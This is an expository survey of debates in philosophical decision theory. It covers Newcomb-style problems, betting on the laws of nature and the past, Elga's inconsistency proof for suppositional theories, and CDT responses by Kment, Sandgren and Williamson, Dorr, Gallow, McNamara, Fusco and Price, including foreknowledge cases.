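With equal credences in the three states, standard CDT values act 1 at about $33 and the other acts at about $7. But under the laws of nature, act 1 can yield only $0 and the other acts only $10. Selective CDT values the acts at exactly $0 and $10. Joyce can't dismiss this case by saying that the agent has no decision to make, because at least two acts are open in every state.

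### Kment's hybrid of the two theories

Kment starts with the rule that an agent who is certain of a fact the decision doesn't causally affect should stay certain of it when supposing any act. Such facts include the laws and, without backwards causation, the whole past. In the arm bet, the agent is certain that yesterday's state and the laws allow a raised arm only if P is false. An agent who follows standard CDT breaks the rule by supposing that they raise their arm while P is true.

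Kment then imagines a version of the agent who knows every unaffected fact. If those facts rule out raising the arm, this better-informed agent cannot assign a value to raising it. Kment concludes that an agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the unaffected facts. To do this, the agent considers every complete description of those facts that might be true. For each act, the agent drops the descriptions that rule it out, scales up the credences in the rest, and averages the act's value over them. The only descriptions left for raising the arm are ones where P is false, so raising it is worth −1. Keeping it down is worth 1.

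The result depends on how many descriptions the agent drops. If the agent is certain that the unaffected facts leave every option open, there is nothing to drop, and the calculation is the same as in CDT. If the agent is certain that those facts settle the choice, the descriptions left for an act are exactly the ones in which the agent does it. Assuming that the act is possible then amounts to assuming that the agent will do it, which gives the same values as EDT. An agent who is unsure takes a weighted average:

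U(A) = *d* × EV(A) + (1 − *d*) × CV(A)

Here *d* is the agent's credence that the unaffected facts settle whether the agent does A, given that those facts are compatible with A. EV(A) is the evidential value of A assuming the facts settle this, and CV(A) is the causal value of A assuming they don't.

This changes some verdicts in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and the agent thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty.

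| The agent's view of the choice | One box | Two boxes | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that unaffected facts settle it | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |
| Certain that they don't | 500,000 | 501,000 | Two boxes |

How many boxes an agent should take depends on whether they think the choice is predetermined, not on whether the predictor is perfect. A determinist should take one box even if the predictor sometimes errs. An agent who is certain that the choice is not predetermined should take both, even if they are certain that the forecast is correct.

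For an agent who is unsure, one-boxing gains 979,000 × *d* from the evidential part and loses 1,000 × (1 − *d*) from the causal part, assuming *d* is the same for both acts. One-boxing is better if *d* is more than 1 in 980. So although Kment's theory contains CDT as a special case, it implies that almost anyone who takes determinism seriously should take one box. Selective CDT implies that the same people should take both, which makes it much easier for a committed two-boxer to accept.

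Kment argues, however, that leaving out impossible outcomes does not go far enough. Suppose somebody tossed a coin yesterday that had a 40% chance of landing heads, and the agent doesn't know how it landed. Raising the arm wins $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Determinism is certain, and the coin is independent of everything else. An agent who raises the arm makes it certain that P is false, so they need heads, which gives a 40% chance of winning. An agent who keeps it down needs tails, which gives a 60% chance.

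Kment's theory gives raising the arm a value of 0.4 and keeping it down a value of 0.6, so it recommends keeping the arm down. CDT gives 0.6*p* + 0.4 for raising it and 0.6*p* for keeping it down, so it recommends raising it. Kment argues that Selective CDT also favours raising the arm, because winning and losing are both lawfully possible with either act.

The agent could get Kment's answer from Selective CDT by using four states, one for each combination of P and the coin, and excluding the act of raising the arm from the two states where P is true. But Sandgren and Williamson use states that specify only how the payoffs depend on the act. Heads is then a single state, because the payoffs are the same whether or not P is true. If *p* is one half, the theory assigns a value of about 0.57 to raising the arm and about 0.43 to keeping it down, so it recommends the act with the lower chance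 of winning.

### How certain the agent must be

Both theories depend on what the agent believes about the laws, and few people are certain that they know the laws of nature. Sandgren and Williamson consider an agent who is only 99% confident that P determines one act and that its negation determines the other. They describe three standards for leaving out an outcome, without choosing between them:

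- Certainty. The agent leaves out nothing, treats the bet like Newcomb's problem and raises the arm.
- High confidence. If the threshold is below 99%, the agent leaves out the two cells and keeps the arm down.
- Knowledge. The answer depends on whether the agent knows that the outcome would break the laws, which may depend on their evidence and on what is at stake.

Under the certainty standard, a tiny loss of confidence reverses the recommendation. Sandgren and Williamson reply that an agent who loses certainty can go from treating an outcome as impossible to treating it as merely unlikely, and causal theorists already count unlikely outcomes. A lower threshold would only move the reversal, for example to between 99% and 98.99%. They suggest that the boundary may be vague, so that for some levels of confidence there is no definite answer.

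The change is more gradual if the agent has a separate state in which nothing determines the choice. In another of Sandgren and Williamson's examples, act 1 pays $10 in a state that determines act 2, $1 in a state that determines act 1, and $10 in a state that determines neither. Act 2 pays $2 in the state that determines it and loses $10 in the others. If the agent gives 60% to the state that determines act 2, 39% to the state that determines act 1, and 1% to the undetermined state, Selective CDT values act 1 at about $1.23 and act 2 at about $1.80. If the agent instead gives them 60%, 30%, and 10%, the values are $3.25 and about $0.29. Standard CDT recommends act 1 in both cases.

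Kment's theory needs no threshold for confidence in determinism, but it also produces a sudden change. If an agent is certain that the past gives one of the two Newcomb options a chance of 99%, 99.9% or 99.99%, the value of one-boxing is 500,000 and that of two-boxing is 501,000, because both options remain possible. If the agent then becomes certain that the past settles the choice, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000. Kment replies that we should expect a jump, because the assumption that an act is possible suddenly provides information about the forecast. This explains the jump, but someone who finds the jump unreasonable could take it as a reason to reject the assumption.

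Both theories also have to limit dominance reasoning, since raising the arm is better whether P is true or false. Kment restricts the dominance principle to states whose probability is the same whichever act is assumed to be possible. The full and empty boxes meet this condition if the agent is sure that nothing settles the choice. P does not, because its probability is zero if raising the arm is possible and one if keeping it down is possible. Sandgren and Williamson limit dominance by removing the cells used in the comparison. Either way, causal independence, which two-boxers have relied on, is no longer enough to justify a dominance argument. Elga uses a companion case, in which the agent bets on the laws themselves, to argue that the problem extends to a wide range of decision theories.

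Ahmed describes a version of the bet in which no outcome is impossible. The laws are chancy, and Q is a proposition about the distant past. Given the laws, Q is 80% likely to be true if the agent's arm stays down and 80% likely to be false if it goes up.

| | Q is true | Q is false | Expected payoff given the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $3 | −$1 | 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.20 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$3 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20 |

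CDT recommends raising the arm, which pays $2 more whether Q is true or false but loses 20 cents on average. Kment's theory gives the same advice if the agent is certain that both acts are open, and under the certainty standard Selective CDT has no outcome to leave out. Sandgren and Williamson leave chancy laws for future work. A causal theorist can treat this bet as another Newcomb problem. But anyone who rejects the original bet because people who raise their arms always lose money will need a reason to accept this one, since they still lose on average.

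## Betting on the laws of nature

The arm bet was on a proposition about the past. Arif Ahmed also describes a simpler bet, on the laws themselves. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) present it through a scientist writing the conclusion of a paper on whether the universe obeys a certain set of deterministic laws. Let D be the proposition that it does. The evidence for D is overwhelming, so suppose the scientist's credence in it is 0.99. The scientist can affirm or deny D, and cares only about being right.

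| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm D | 1 | 0 |
| Deny D | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that the scientist should affirm D. Writing a sentence doesn't influence the laws, and the scientist doesn't know of any unreachable outcomes in the table, since either act might occur in either state. Yet if causal decision theory (CDT) uses Lewis's small miracles, it never ranks affirming above denying and usually ranks denying higher.

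### How a small miracle favours denial

There are three situations to consider.

- D is true and the scientist affirms it. In the nearest world where the scientist denies D, the past is the same until a small miracle just before the choice. That past and D together lead to affirming, so D must be false in the world with the miracle. The scientist would therefore have been right to deny it.
- D is true and the scientist denies it. In the nearest world where the scientist affirms D, a miracle again makes D false. The scientist is wrong, and would have been wrong either way.
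- D is false. Assume for now that it would be false whatever the scientist wrote. Denying is then right and affirming is wrong.

Suppose the scientist thinks affirming and denying are equally likely, whether or not D is true.

| Situation | Credence | If the scientist affirmed D | If the scientist denied D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true, scientist affirms | 0.495 | Right | Right |
| D is true, scientist denies | 0.495 | Wrong | Wrong |
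| D is false | 0.01 | Wrong | Right |

Affirming has an expected utility of 0.495 and denying has 0.505. Both values rise as the scientist becomes more confident of affirming, but denying stays ahead by 0.01, which is the credence that D is false.

Kment gives a proof that doesn't need the assumption about the third situation. Suppose affirming D would be right. Then D is true in the nearest world where the scientist affirms it. Yesterday, that world was in the same state as the nearest world where the scientist denies D. If D were true in both worlds, they would have the same history, including the same choice. So D is false in the denying world, and denying it would be right as well. The credence that denying D would be right therefore can't be lower than the credence that affirming it would be. McNamara adds that CDT *requires* denial if the agent gives any credence to the possibility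 that D would be false whichever act they chose.

Lewis's formula can give the sensible answer. If "D is true" and "D is false" count as dependency hypotheses, affirming is worth 0.99 and denying 0.01. Williamson and Sandgren point out that the formula with counterfactuals must use different states, which specify whether each act would be right. They think D and its negation are the proper states, because everyone agrees that the scientist can't influence the laws. But a causal theorist who explains influence through counterfactuals then needs counterfactuals that don't make the laws depend on what the scientist writes.

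### Three claims that cannot all be true

Ahmed showed that one version of CDT after another goes wrong in this case. Elga compares this to whack-a-mole, because a version nobody has thought of yet might avoid the problem. He proves a result that covers a family of theories at once.

Suppositional decision theories value an act A by its expected utility under Pᴬ, the agent's credences on the supposition that they do A. The rule for supposition only has to make Pᴬ a probability function that gives A a probability of 1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is a suppositional theory, and so are the versions of CDT from Stalnaker, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce. The rule doesn't take the agent's utilities into account, so if the agent's credences stay the same, they must suppose an act in the same way whatever the prizes are.

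The proof uses two cases. In Betting on the Laws, the agent affirms D by raising a hand and denies it by keeping the hand down, and their credence in D is above one half. In Newcomb on the Past, the agent has the same credences and options but values different things. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises the hand now. The agent assigns value M to H's being true and value T to keeping the hand down, where M and T are both positive.

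| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the hand | M | 0 |
| Keep it down | M + T | T |

If M is 1,000,000 and T is 1,000, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box. The agent has no influence over 1900, and keeping the hand down is better by T whether H is true or false. Elga shows that these three claims are inconsistent:

- Bet: in Betting on the Laws, the agent should affirm D.
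- Two-box: in Newcomb on the Past, the agent should keep the hand down.
- Suppositional: some suppositional theory gives the right answer in every case of both kinds.

To prove this, let *a* to *f* be the probabilities that the theory's rule for supposition gives to each combination of H and D.

| | H and D | H without D | Neither H nor D | D without H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing the hand goes up | *a* | *b* | *c* | 0 |
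| Supposing it stays down | 0 | *d* | *f* | *e* |

The two zeros follow from the definition of H. If D is true and the hand goes up, the state in 1900 was one that leads to this under D, so H is true. If H and D are both true, the hand can't stay down. Each row adds up to 1. The rest of the proof goes like this:

1. In Betting on the Laws, raising the hand wins if D is true, so it is worth *a*. Keeping it down wins if D is false, so it is worth *d* + *f*. By Bet, *d* + *f* < *a*.
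2. In Newcomb on the Past, raising the hand is worth M(*a* + *b*). Keeping it down is worth (M + T)*d* + T*e* + T*f*, which equals M*d* + T because *d* + *e* + *f* = 1. By Two-box, M(*a* + *b*) < M*d* + T.
3. Rearranging gives *a* + *b* − *d* < T/M.
4. Two-box applies however small T is compared with M. So *a* + *b* − *d* can't be above zero, which means that *a* ≤ *d* − *b*.
5. Lines 1 and 4 together give *d* + *f* < *d* − *b*, so *f* + *b* < 0.
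6. But *f* and *b* are probabilities, and probabilities can't be negative.

The fourth line requires the dominance argument to hold for prizes of every size. With only the usual prizes, the proof would show that *f* + *b* is below 0.001, which is a severe restriction but not a contradiction. A causal theorist has no reason to object to this step, because the argument for two-boxing does not depend on the size of the bonus.

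The two-boxing verdict requires that H not become less likely when the agent supposes that the hand stays down. But D is false in every possible world where H is true and the hand stays down. Keeping H as likely as before under this supposition therefore lowers the probability of D, which the scientist needs to stay high.

Elga also shows directly that a suppositional theory can't hold both propositions fixed. If supposing either act leaves the probability of H unchanged, then *a* + *b* = *d*. If it leaves the probability of D unchanged, then *a* = *e*, and both equal P(D). Substituting these into *d* + *e* + *f* = 1 gives 2*a* + *b* + *f* = 1, so *a* is at most one half, which contradicts the agent's belief that D is more likely than not.

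Giving up Bet is the least attractive response, although it has some support. If laws are little more than summaries of what happens, as a deflationary view holds, a present choice might influence what the laws are. Adam Bales has expressed some sympathy for this idea. But it is hard to believe that a scientist may deny a theory on these grounds when she has overwhelming evidence for it.

Evidential theorists reject Two-box, as do defenders of theories that leave out unreachable outcomes, such as Kment's. Joyce's reply to the arm bet would also apply here if dominance arguments don't cover decisions like Newcomb on the Past. Others reject Suppositional. According to Elga, Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory is consistent with both verdicts, though it faces a proposed counterexample. The more detailed replies change which worlds an agent considers when supposing an act.

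### Letting the distant past vary

*Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) starts from a puzzle about blinking. If you had blinked once more while reading the last sentence, the distant past would presumably have been the same, and so would the laws. But under determinism, the past and the laws together entail that you didn't blink that extra time. So we have to give up at least one of the fixed past, the fixed laws, the principle that lets us combine the two counterfactuals, and the assumption that anything could have been different at all. Dorr gives up the fixed past.

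One of Dorr's examples, which McNamara repeats, shows why giving up the laws seems worse. Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. Suppose a different present would require a miracle. Then Frank would have been wrong all along if someone had merely brought him a glass of water, which sounds absurd. On Dorr's account, the nearest world where Frank gets the water obeys all our laws and looks like ours on a large scale, but its microscopic history is different all the way back.

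With these counterfactuals, CDT recommends that the scientist affirm D, because D would have been true whatever the scientist wrote. CDT can still recommend taking two boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem, since the forecast and the money are part of the large-scale past. But H depends on the exact state of the world in 1900, which would have been different if the agent's hand had moved differently. So the dominance argument fails in Newcomb on the Past, and the agent should raise the hand. Elga suggests a defender of this view could tolerate the result because the agent has such eccentric values.

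The drawback is that an agent can now make mistakes when betting on the past. Gallow describes an agent who is certain that the laws are deterministic and that the universe began in state *c*.

| | It began in *c* | It did not begin in *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | $11 |

Bet 1 is clearly the better bet. But an agent who takes it and reasons as Dorr suggests will think that if they had taken bet 2, the universe would have begun differently and they would have won $11. An agent who takes bet 2 wins $1 and thinks bet 1 would have paid nothing. Bet 2 looks $1 better in both cases, so CDT recommends it, although the agent is certain that bet 2 pays $1 and bet 1 pays $10.

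Dorr can say that people don't normally care about exact microscopic facts about the distant past, whereas scientists devote their lives to finding the laws. Williamson and Sandgren accept this as a point about ordinary speech but not as a defence of the bet. They imagine a scientist with overwhelming evidence that the universe was once in a particular state, who must affirm or deny that it was. In their view, it would be "cold comfort" to lose money while reflecting that one's theory of counterfactuals fits everyday English. They also think causal theorists can't dismiss the case as far-fetched, since Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too.

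Kment has a second bet on the laws of nature, with the same target. The payoffs are the same as in the arm bet, but the agent now bets that the laws of nature, together with the *actual* universe's state at noon yesterday, make it necessary that the arm stays down. Here the word "actual" fixes the past, whereas in the arm bet it fixed the laws. If the laws would be the same whatever the agent did, the act makes no difference to whether this proposition is true. The calculation is then the same as for the arm bet, so CDT again recommends raising the arm, although the agent knows that anyone who does so loses $1. Letting the past vary instead of the laws therefore doesn't get rid of bad bets, because someone can rewrite the bet to refer to the actual past.

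### Keeping both the past and the laws

Williamson and Sandgren propose keeping both by allowing the agent to consider impossible worlds, an idea they take from Daniel Nolan. If D is true and the scientist affirms it, the nearest world where the scientist denies it has the same past and the same laws. That world is impossible, because the past and the laws determine that the scientist affirms D. But impossible worlds can still be more or less similar to ours. For example, one where Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much closer than one where every proposition is true.

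The theory needs two rules about similarity. It must allow some impossible worlds to be nearer than possible ones, or the nearest worlds would again contain small miracles. It must also keep impossibilities to a minimum, or the nearest world where the scientist denies D might be one where the scientist also affirms D, and so is right.

Affirming would then be right if and only if D is true, and denying would be right if and only if D is false. CDT values affirming at 0.99 and denying at 0.01. The zeros in Elga's table no longer follow, because supposing that the hand stays down can give some probability to a world where H and D are both true.

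Allowing impossible worlds also provides a reply to Ahmed's argument that any theory worth calling causal must permit denying D. Ahmed's principle is that an act is rational if it does at least as well as its only alternative in every pair of worlds that agree on all the particular facts the choice doesn't influence. Denying D passes this test if only possible worlds count, because D can't be true in both worlds of such a pair. It fails if impossible worlds count too, because in some of them the past and the laws are the same and the scientist is wrong to deny D.

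A drawback of this theory is that what would happen may be contradictory. Wolfgang Schwarz had suggested something similar in *Decision-making under determinism*, but worried about how an agent could assign a value to an inconsistent outcome. Williamson and Sandgren base the value on whichever outcome holds in the impossible world, such as being right or wrong. This handles the scientist's case, but it adds considerably to decision theory to solve one kind of bet.

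Another interpretation of the bet avoids impossible worlds. On this interpretation, scientists who argue about the laws are arguing about the laws of the actual world. If a scientist had denied D, a small miracle would have made D false in the world where the denial happened, but it would still have been true that the actual world obeys D. So a scientist who wins by affirming that the actual world obeys D would have lost by denying it. The agent considers only possible worlds, including ones with miracles, but judges the answer by the laws of the actual world.

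If someone insists that the bet is about the laws of whichever world comes about, Williamson and Sandgren reply that this isn't a genuine decision, because it breaks their condition on states that "you can't make a difference to how you can make a difference." They doubt that anyone has clear intuitions about betting on the laws of the world they would be in if they acted differently. That doubt seems fair, but their reply leaves CDT with no advice for someone who does care about such a bet.

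Neither approach deals with unreachable outcomes, and both make some cases worse by giving CDT a clear answer where it might otherwise have had none. Suppose someone offers you a bet that costs $10 if you actually take it and pays $100 if you actually don't. Declining costs nothing. If you are 90% sure that you will decline, and "actually" refers to what you do in this world, CDT values the bet at 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 10 = $89, even though nobody who takes the bet can win it.

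Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their account with Selective CDT, which leaves out the possibility of winning the bet and so values taking it at −$10. The combination also works if a physicist tells the scientist that D, if true, determines that the scientist will deny it. The scientist then cannot be right by affirming D, so Selective CDT recommends denial. But Selective CDT also recommends that an agent who knows D is true raise their hand in Newcomb on the Past if M is greater than T, so such an agent still has to give up the two-boxing verdict.

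Gallow tries to hold both the past and the laws fixed without considering any contradictory world. On this account, a causal counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. To evaluate a different choice, we change the choice in the model and leave alone everything the choice doesn't influence. One model contains the choice and whether any law is violated, and supports "if you had chosen differently, there would have been no violation." Another contains the choice and the initial state of the universe, and supports "if you had chosen differently, the initial state would have been the same." CDT can therefore recommend sensible bets on both the laws and the initial state.

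It doesn't follow that the laws and the initial state would both have been the same. Showing that would require a single model containing the choice, the laws and the initial state. Gallow doesn't allow such a model, because a model's variables must be able to vary independently, and the laws and initial state together permit only one choice. Gallow has a separate reason for this restriction. Suppose someone rolls a five, and a model treats "the die lands high" and "the die lands odd" as independent variables. The model would support "if the die hadn't landed high, it would still have landed odd," which seems false.

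Elga's second proof shows that Gallow must give up Suppositional, since no single probability function can keep both H and D fixed. On Gallow's theory, the agent uses partial descriptions of what would happen and never fits them together into one world. This is a problem when a bet depends on the laws and the past together. Suppose bet 1 pays $10 if no law is ever violated *and* the universe began in *c*, and nothing otherwise. Bet 2 pays $1 if both are true and $11 otherwise. Gallow's theory doesn't determine what would happen if the agent switched bets, so it doesn't determine which bet the agent should take.

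Gallow thinks this silence is reasonable, because it isn't obvious that the combination is outside the agent's control. You can't control whether a tossed coin lands heads or whether it lands tails, but you can make sure it does neither by not tossing it.

Schwarz (2023), in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, makes this point with a different combination of bets. Someone offers you a favourable bet that no law is violated, and then a favourable bet that the initial state was *c*. On Gallow's theory, you should accept each one. A single deal that combines their payoffs should surely be just as good, but the theory can't evaluate it. Gallow replies in a comment on the post that it can be rational to bet that a coin won't land heads, and rational to bet that it won't land tails, but irrational to bet that both are true when you take the bet by tossing the coin.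 This doesn't quite answer the objection, because Schwarz's deal still pays something if only one of the two propositions is true, so it is a sum of two bets and not a bet on the conjunction of the propositions.

Schwarz also finds a gap in the conditions for a correct model. Suppose a model describes the laws without giving the value of a constant they contain. The laws under this description, the initial state and the agent's choice can vary independently, so the model is allowed. Now suppose someone who is sure that a certain past event happened declines to bet that it didn't. According to the model, if they had made the bet, the constant would have been different and the event would never have happened. Gallow accepted that a simplification in the published theory had caused this problem, and pointed to a stricter condition from an earlier paper, that a model's equations must hold in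 nearby worlds as well as in ours. Schwarz finds that strange, since a world with a miracle may well have a different causal structure.

### Supposing differently in different bets

Another way to give up Suppositional is to let the rule for supposition depend on the decision. McNamara does this by holding fixed the answers to salient questions. The act must not influence these answers, and each answer must be compatible with every option. In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether D is true. If D is true, it would still have been true if the scientist had written the opposite, so affirming is worth 0.99. The same rule gives the right result for Frank's glass of water, since the debate is about whether the law is true.

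McNamara calculates the probabilities with a procedure like drawing from an urn that contains every world the agent thinks might be actual. Worlds are drawn one at a time without replacement, with chances that match the agent's credences, and the first is treated as the actual world. To find out what would happen if the agent did A, one keeps drawing from the worlds where the salient question has the same answer as in the first, until reaching one where the agent does A. The agent therefore never has to consider a world they have already ruled out, and in Betting on the Laws the past changes in whatever way the different choice requires.

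In cases like the arm bet, where two salient questions compete, McNamara merges them into a question coarse enough to be compatible with both. The only such question here is a trivial one that excludes nothing, so the agent draws from the whole urn. The probability that the first world drawn where they do A is a particular world then equals their credence in that world given A, so CDT and EDT agree. If we treat Newcomb on the Past the same way, the agent should raise the hand, and McNamara rejects Elga's suggestion that causal theorists are under pressure to say otherwise.

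McNamara's theory still recommends taking two boxes in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The question "was the forecast right?" doesn't compete with "is the box full?", because the agent's choice influences whether the forecast was right. But the theory depends on knowing which questions a decision raises. Elga had called this kind of approach worth exploring, and warned that the right rule wouldn't be obvious for choices that combine the two cases. Merging the questions gives an answer, but only by applying EDT in exactly the cases where the rival theories disagree. A causal theorist who finds the dominance argument convincing will want to know why the theory no longer holds the past fixed in those cases.

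In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco aims to keep both of Elga's verdicts by treating the laws as a predictor. The agent is sure that some set of laws has "predicted" their choice, and is confident that the set is D. H is then the proposition that D predicts a raised hand. An agent who leans towards raising the hand becomes more confident in H.

This matters because the prizes can change what an agent expects to do. One of Fusco's examples involves someone in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if the forecast was that they would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if the forecast was that they would go. The agent starts out 75% confident of staying:

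- Stay: 0.75 × 10 = $7.50
- Go: 0.25 × 15 = $3.75

Staying looks better, so the agent becomes more confident of staying, which makes staying look better still. In a second problem, a different predictor has put $20 in the agent's bank account if it forecast that they would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus either way. This is a Newcomb problem. Going is better by $5 whatever the forecast was, so the agent becomes more confident of going. The two problems lead to different credences from the same starting point.

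According to Fusco, Elga's proof shows that no agent can get both verdicts while calculating with the same credences, but it does not rule out an agent who starts with the same credences and gets both. Such an agent might become confident of raising the hand when offered a bet on D, and of keeping it down when offered Newcomb on the Past.

Someone might reply by offering the agent both bets at once. Fusco points out that combining the prizes creates a new decision problem. Suppose keeping the hand down earns $1,000 and being right about D earns another $2,000. If D is true, as the agent expects, raising the hand gains $2,000 and gives up $1,000. If being right about D earns only $100 instead, keeping the hand down is better in every state. CDT is committed to keeping the hand down only when the $1,000 is larger than the prize for being right, because otherwise neither act dominates.

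Fusco's account relies on the agent being able to change their credences about what they will do. If one option really is impossible, Fusco writes, "I can choose which option I (justifiedly!) believe it is." Fusco takes no position on whether a different act would have meant a different past or different laws.

This neutrality is hard to maintain. Fusco accepts the two zeros in Elga's table, and accepts that supposing an act shouldn't change the probability of anything the agent knows the act doesn't influence. Elga's second proof then applies to any credences on which D is more likely than not, including those an agent has at the end of deliberation. A change of credence doesn't help someone who uses small miracles either, since denying D was the better choice however confident the scientist was of affirming it. To get both verdicts, the agent would have to hold D fixed in one bet and H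 in the other. Fusco therefore seems to need something like McNamara's changing rule for supposition as well as the changing credences.

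## Choosing after learning how things will turn out

In the bets on the past and the laws, the agent reasoned from facts that were already settled, but an agent might also learn about the future. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a case called Foreknown Loss, in which someone is about to toss a fair coin and offers the agent a bet that costs $50 and pays $150 on heads. The agent would gain $100 on heads and lose $50 on tails, so at even odds the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25. Before the agent decides, a reliable oracle announces that the coin will land tails.

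The agent should obviously refuse, but it is less obvious that causal decision theory (CDT) implies this. Lewis called such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and set them aside. Lewis, Sobel and Rabinowicz discussed the differences between versions of CDT in the early 1980s, according to Rabinowicz's *Letters from Long Ago*. In a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, Lewis suggested that the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that fails in these cases. The letter appears in Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), which uses foreknowledge to argue that CDT gets causation wrong.

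### How foreknowledge differs from a prediction

Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge that is at least partly about the future and results from the future events themselves. Knowing that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't count, because that knowledge comes from past winters. An oracle might be a time traveller, or might have eyes that detect particles from the future. The agent trusts what the oracle says about the future as they would trust an ordinary witness to past events.

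An ordinary predictor works from existing evidence, such as the agent's character, but an oracle's report is an effect of the event it describes. If the agent's act influences that event, the act also influences what the oracle has already said. Causal theorists usually hold the past fixed because acts don't influence it, but in this case part of the past may depend on the act.

The oracle's report may also affect what the agent decides. The choice then helps to cause the event, the event causes the report, and the report helps to cause the choice. As Gallow points out, the agent can't suppose a different choice while holding all the causes of the actual choice fixed, because the choice is one of its own causes.

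### Three ways to suppose that the agent bets

In Foreknown Loss, betting doesn't influence the coin, but CDT's advice still depends on how the agent supposes that they bet. Let *c* be the agent's credence that they will bet, and assume that they trust the oracle completely.

| What the agent supposes about the coin | Value of betting |
|---|---|
| It would have a 50% chance of heads | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25 |
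| It would land as it actually will if the agent does in fact bet, and otherwise would have a 50% chance of heads | *c* × (−50) + (1 − *c*) × 25 = 25 − 75*c* |
| It would land as it actually will, whether or not the agent in fact bets | −50 |

Refusing the bet is worth zero, so an agent who uses only the chances will bet, whatever the oracle says. Gallow reads Lewis's formula this way because its states specify chances.

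The middle row adds Strong Centering, the requirement that if the agent does an act, then supposing that act should lead to the world they are actually in. Rabinowicz defends a version of CDT that meets this requirement, and Gallow accepts it too. Even with this requirement, an agent who is less than one-third confident that they will bet would still have a reason to bet, even though they know they would lose.

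To get the right answer, Gallow also requires the agent to hold fixed everything causally independent of the act, including the results of chance events. The argument uses an observation by Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin then lands heads. It seems certain, not 50% likely, that you would have won if you had taken the bet, because betting would not have affected the toss. Under this rule, an agent who knows that the coin will land tails values the bet at −$50.

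Another response denies that the coin still has a 50% chance of heads. In *No Crystal Balls*, Spencer (2018) argues that the present can't contain information about parts of the future that are still undetermined. According to Gallow, Spencer thinks that an agent who knows the coin will land tails should give heads a chance of zero, so even a formula that uses chances would value the bet at −$50. Gallow keeps the chance at 50% and lets the agent's credence differ from it. The case doesn't depend on foreknowledge being possible, since an agent could reasonably take seriously the possibility of having it.

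### Price's bet and a dilemma for Lewis

In Price's version, the news depends on whether the agent bets. The agent can bet for free on either heads, to win $100, or tails, to win $50. The coin is fair, but an informant with a crystal ball says it will land tails about 99% of the time when the agent bets and about half the time when the agent doesn't.

| | Using the chances | Using the informant's figures |
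|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 0.5 × 100 = $50 | 0.01 × 100 = $1 |
| Bet on tails | 0.5 × 50 = $25 | 0.99 × 50 = $49.50 |

Lewis held that an agent's credences should normally match the known chances, but he made an exception for evidence of this kind. So the agent's credence in tails should be 99%, and if they have to bet on heads or tails, CDT can recommend tails.

In another version, the agent can also decline to bet. The 99% is then only their credence in tails *given that they bet*, and Lewis insisted that CDT use credences that aren't conditional on the act. Price takes the unconditional credence in tails to be 50%, which makes heads the better bet. But it would be odd for an agent to switch from tails to heads merely because they could also turn down free money. CDT could recommend heads in both versions, but that would ignore the crystal ball. Recommending tails in both would seem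 to abandon CDT for evidential decision theory (EDT).

Price's figure of 50% is questionable. An agent with credence *b* that they will bet should have an unconditional credence in tails of 0.99*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*). If *b* is above about 0.34, that credence is more than two-thirds, and CDT recommends tails. Since the bets are free, the agent should be confident that they will bet. Price would probably object to using *b*, because Price thinks that agents have no credences about an act while deliberating about it. So the supposed conflict in Lewis's views depends partly on whether people can predict their own choices while making them.

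Price also constructs a bet with the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Tomorrow the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails tonight, and nothing if it lands heads. The crystal ball shows tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The usual complaint against one-boxers, that they gave up $1,000, still applies here, but it doesn't apply to the simpler bet, where someone who bet on tails and won would have won nothing by betting on heads. A causal theorist might therefore concede Price's point about the simpler bet but still take both boxes.

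### Price's blend of causal and evidential reasoning

Price wants to block that defense by changing what causal theorists mean by causation. The proposal is modeled on the philosopher Ned Hall's view of chance as an expert on what credences agents should have given their evidence. For Hall, news from a crystal ball can't conflict with chance, because an expert would take the news into account.

Price suggests that causation is an expert on a different subject, how likely outcomes are given the agent's acts. Roughly, an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert who was deciding whether to do the act would treat it as evidence about the outcome. Price sums up the relation between the theories as:

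CDT = EDT + CP

CP is the principle that an agent's causal beliefs should guide their credences in outcomes given acts. In Price's sense of causation, taking one box in the crystal ball case causes the coin to land tails. The agent should then take one box under both CDT and EDT.

This seems to have an absurd consequence in Price's version of the smoking lesion case, where a gene causes both the smoking and the cancer. Declining a cigarette might be good evidence of lacking the gene, but it can't remove the gene. Price replies that the evidence disappears from the agent's point of view while they deliberate. We can test this by imagining that people are assigned at random to smoke or not. The two groups would have the gene equally often, so the agent may as well smoke.

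Random assignment also distinguishes two kinds of Newcomb predictor. A seer who foresees the actual choice would be right even about people who chose by a random device, so those assigned one box would still get rich. An ordinary predictor who relies on people's psychology would forecast random choices poorly. Price therefore recommends taking one box with the seer and two boxes with a realistic predictor.

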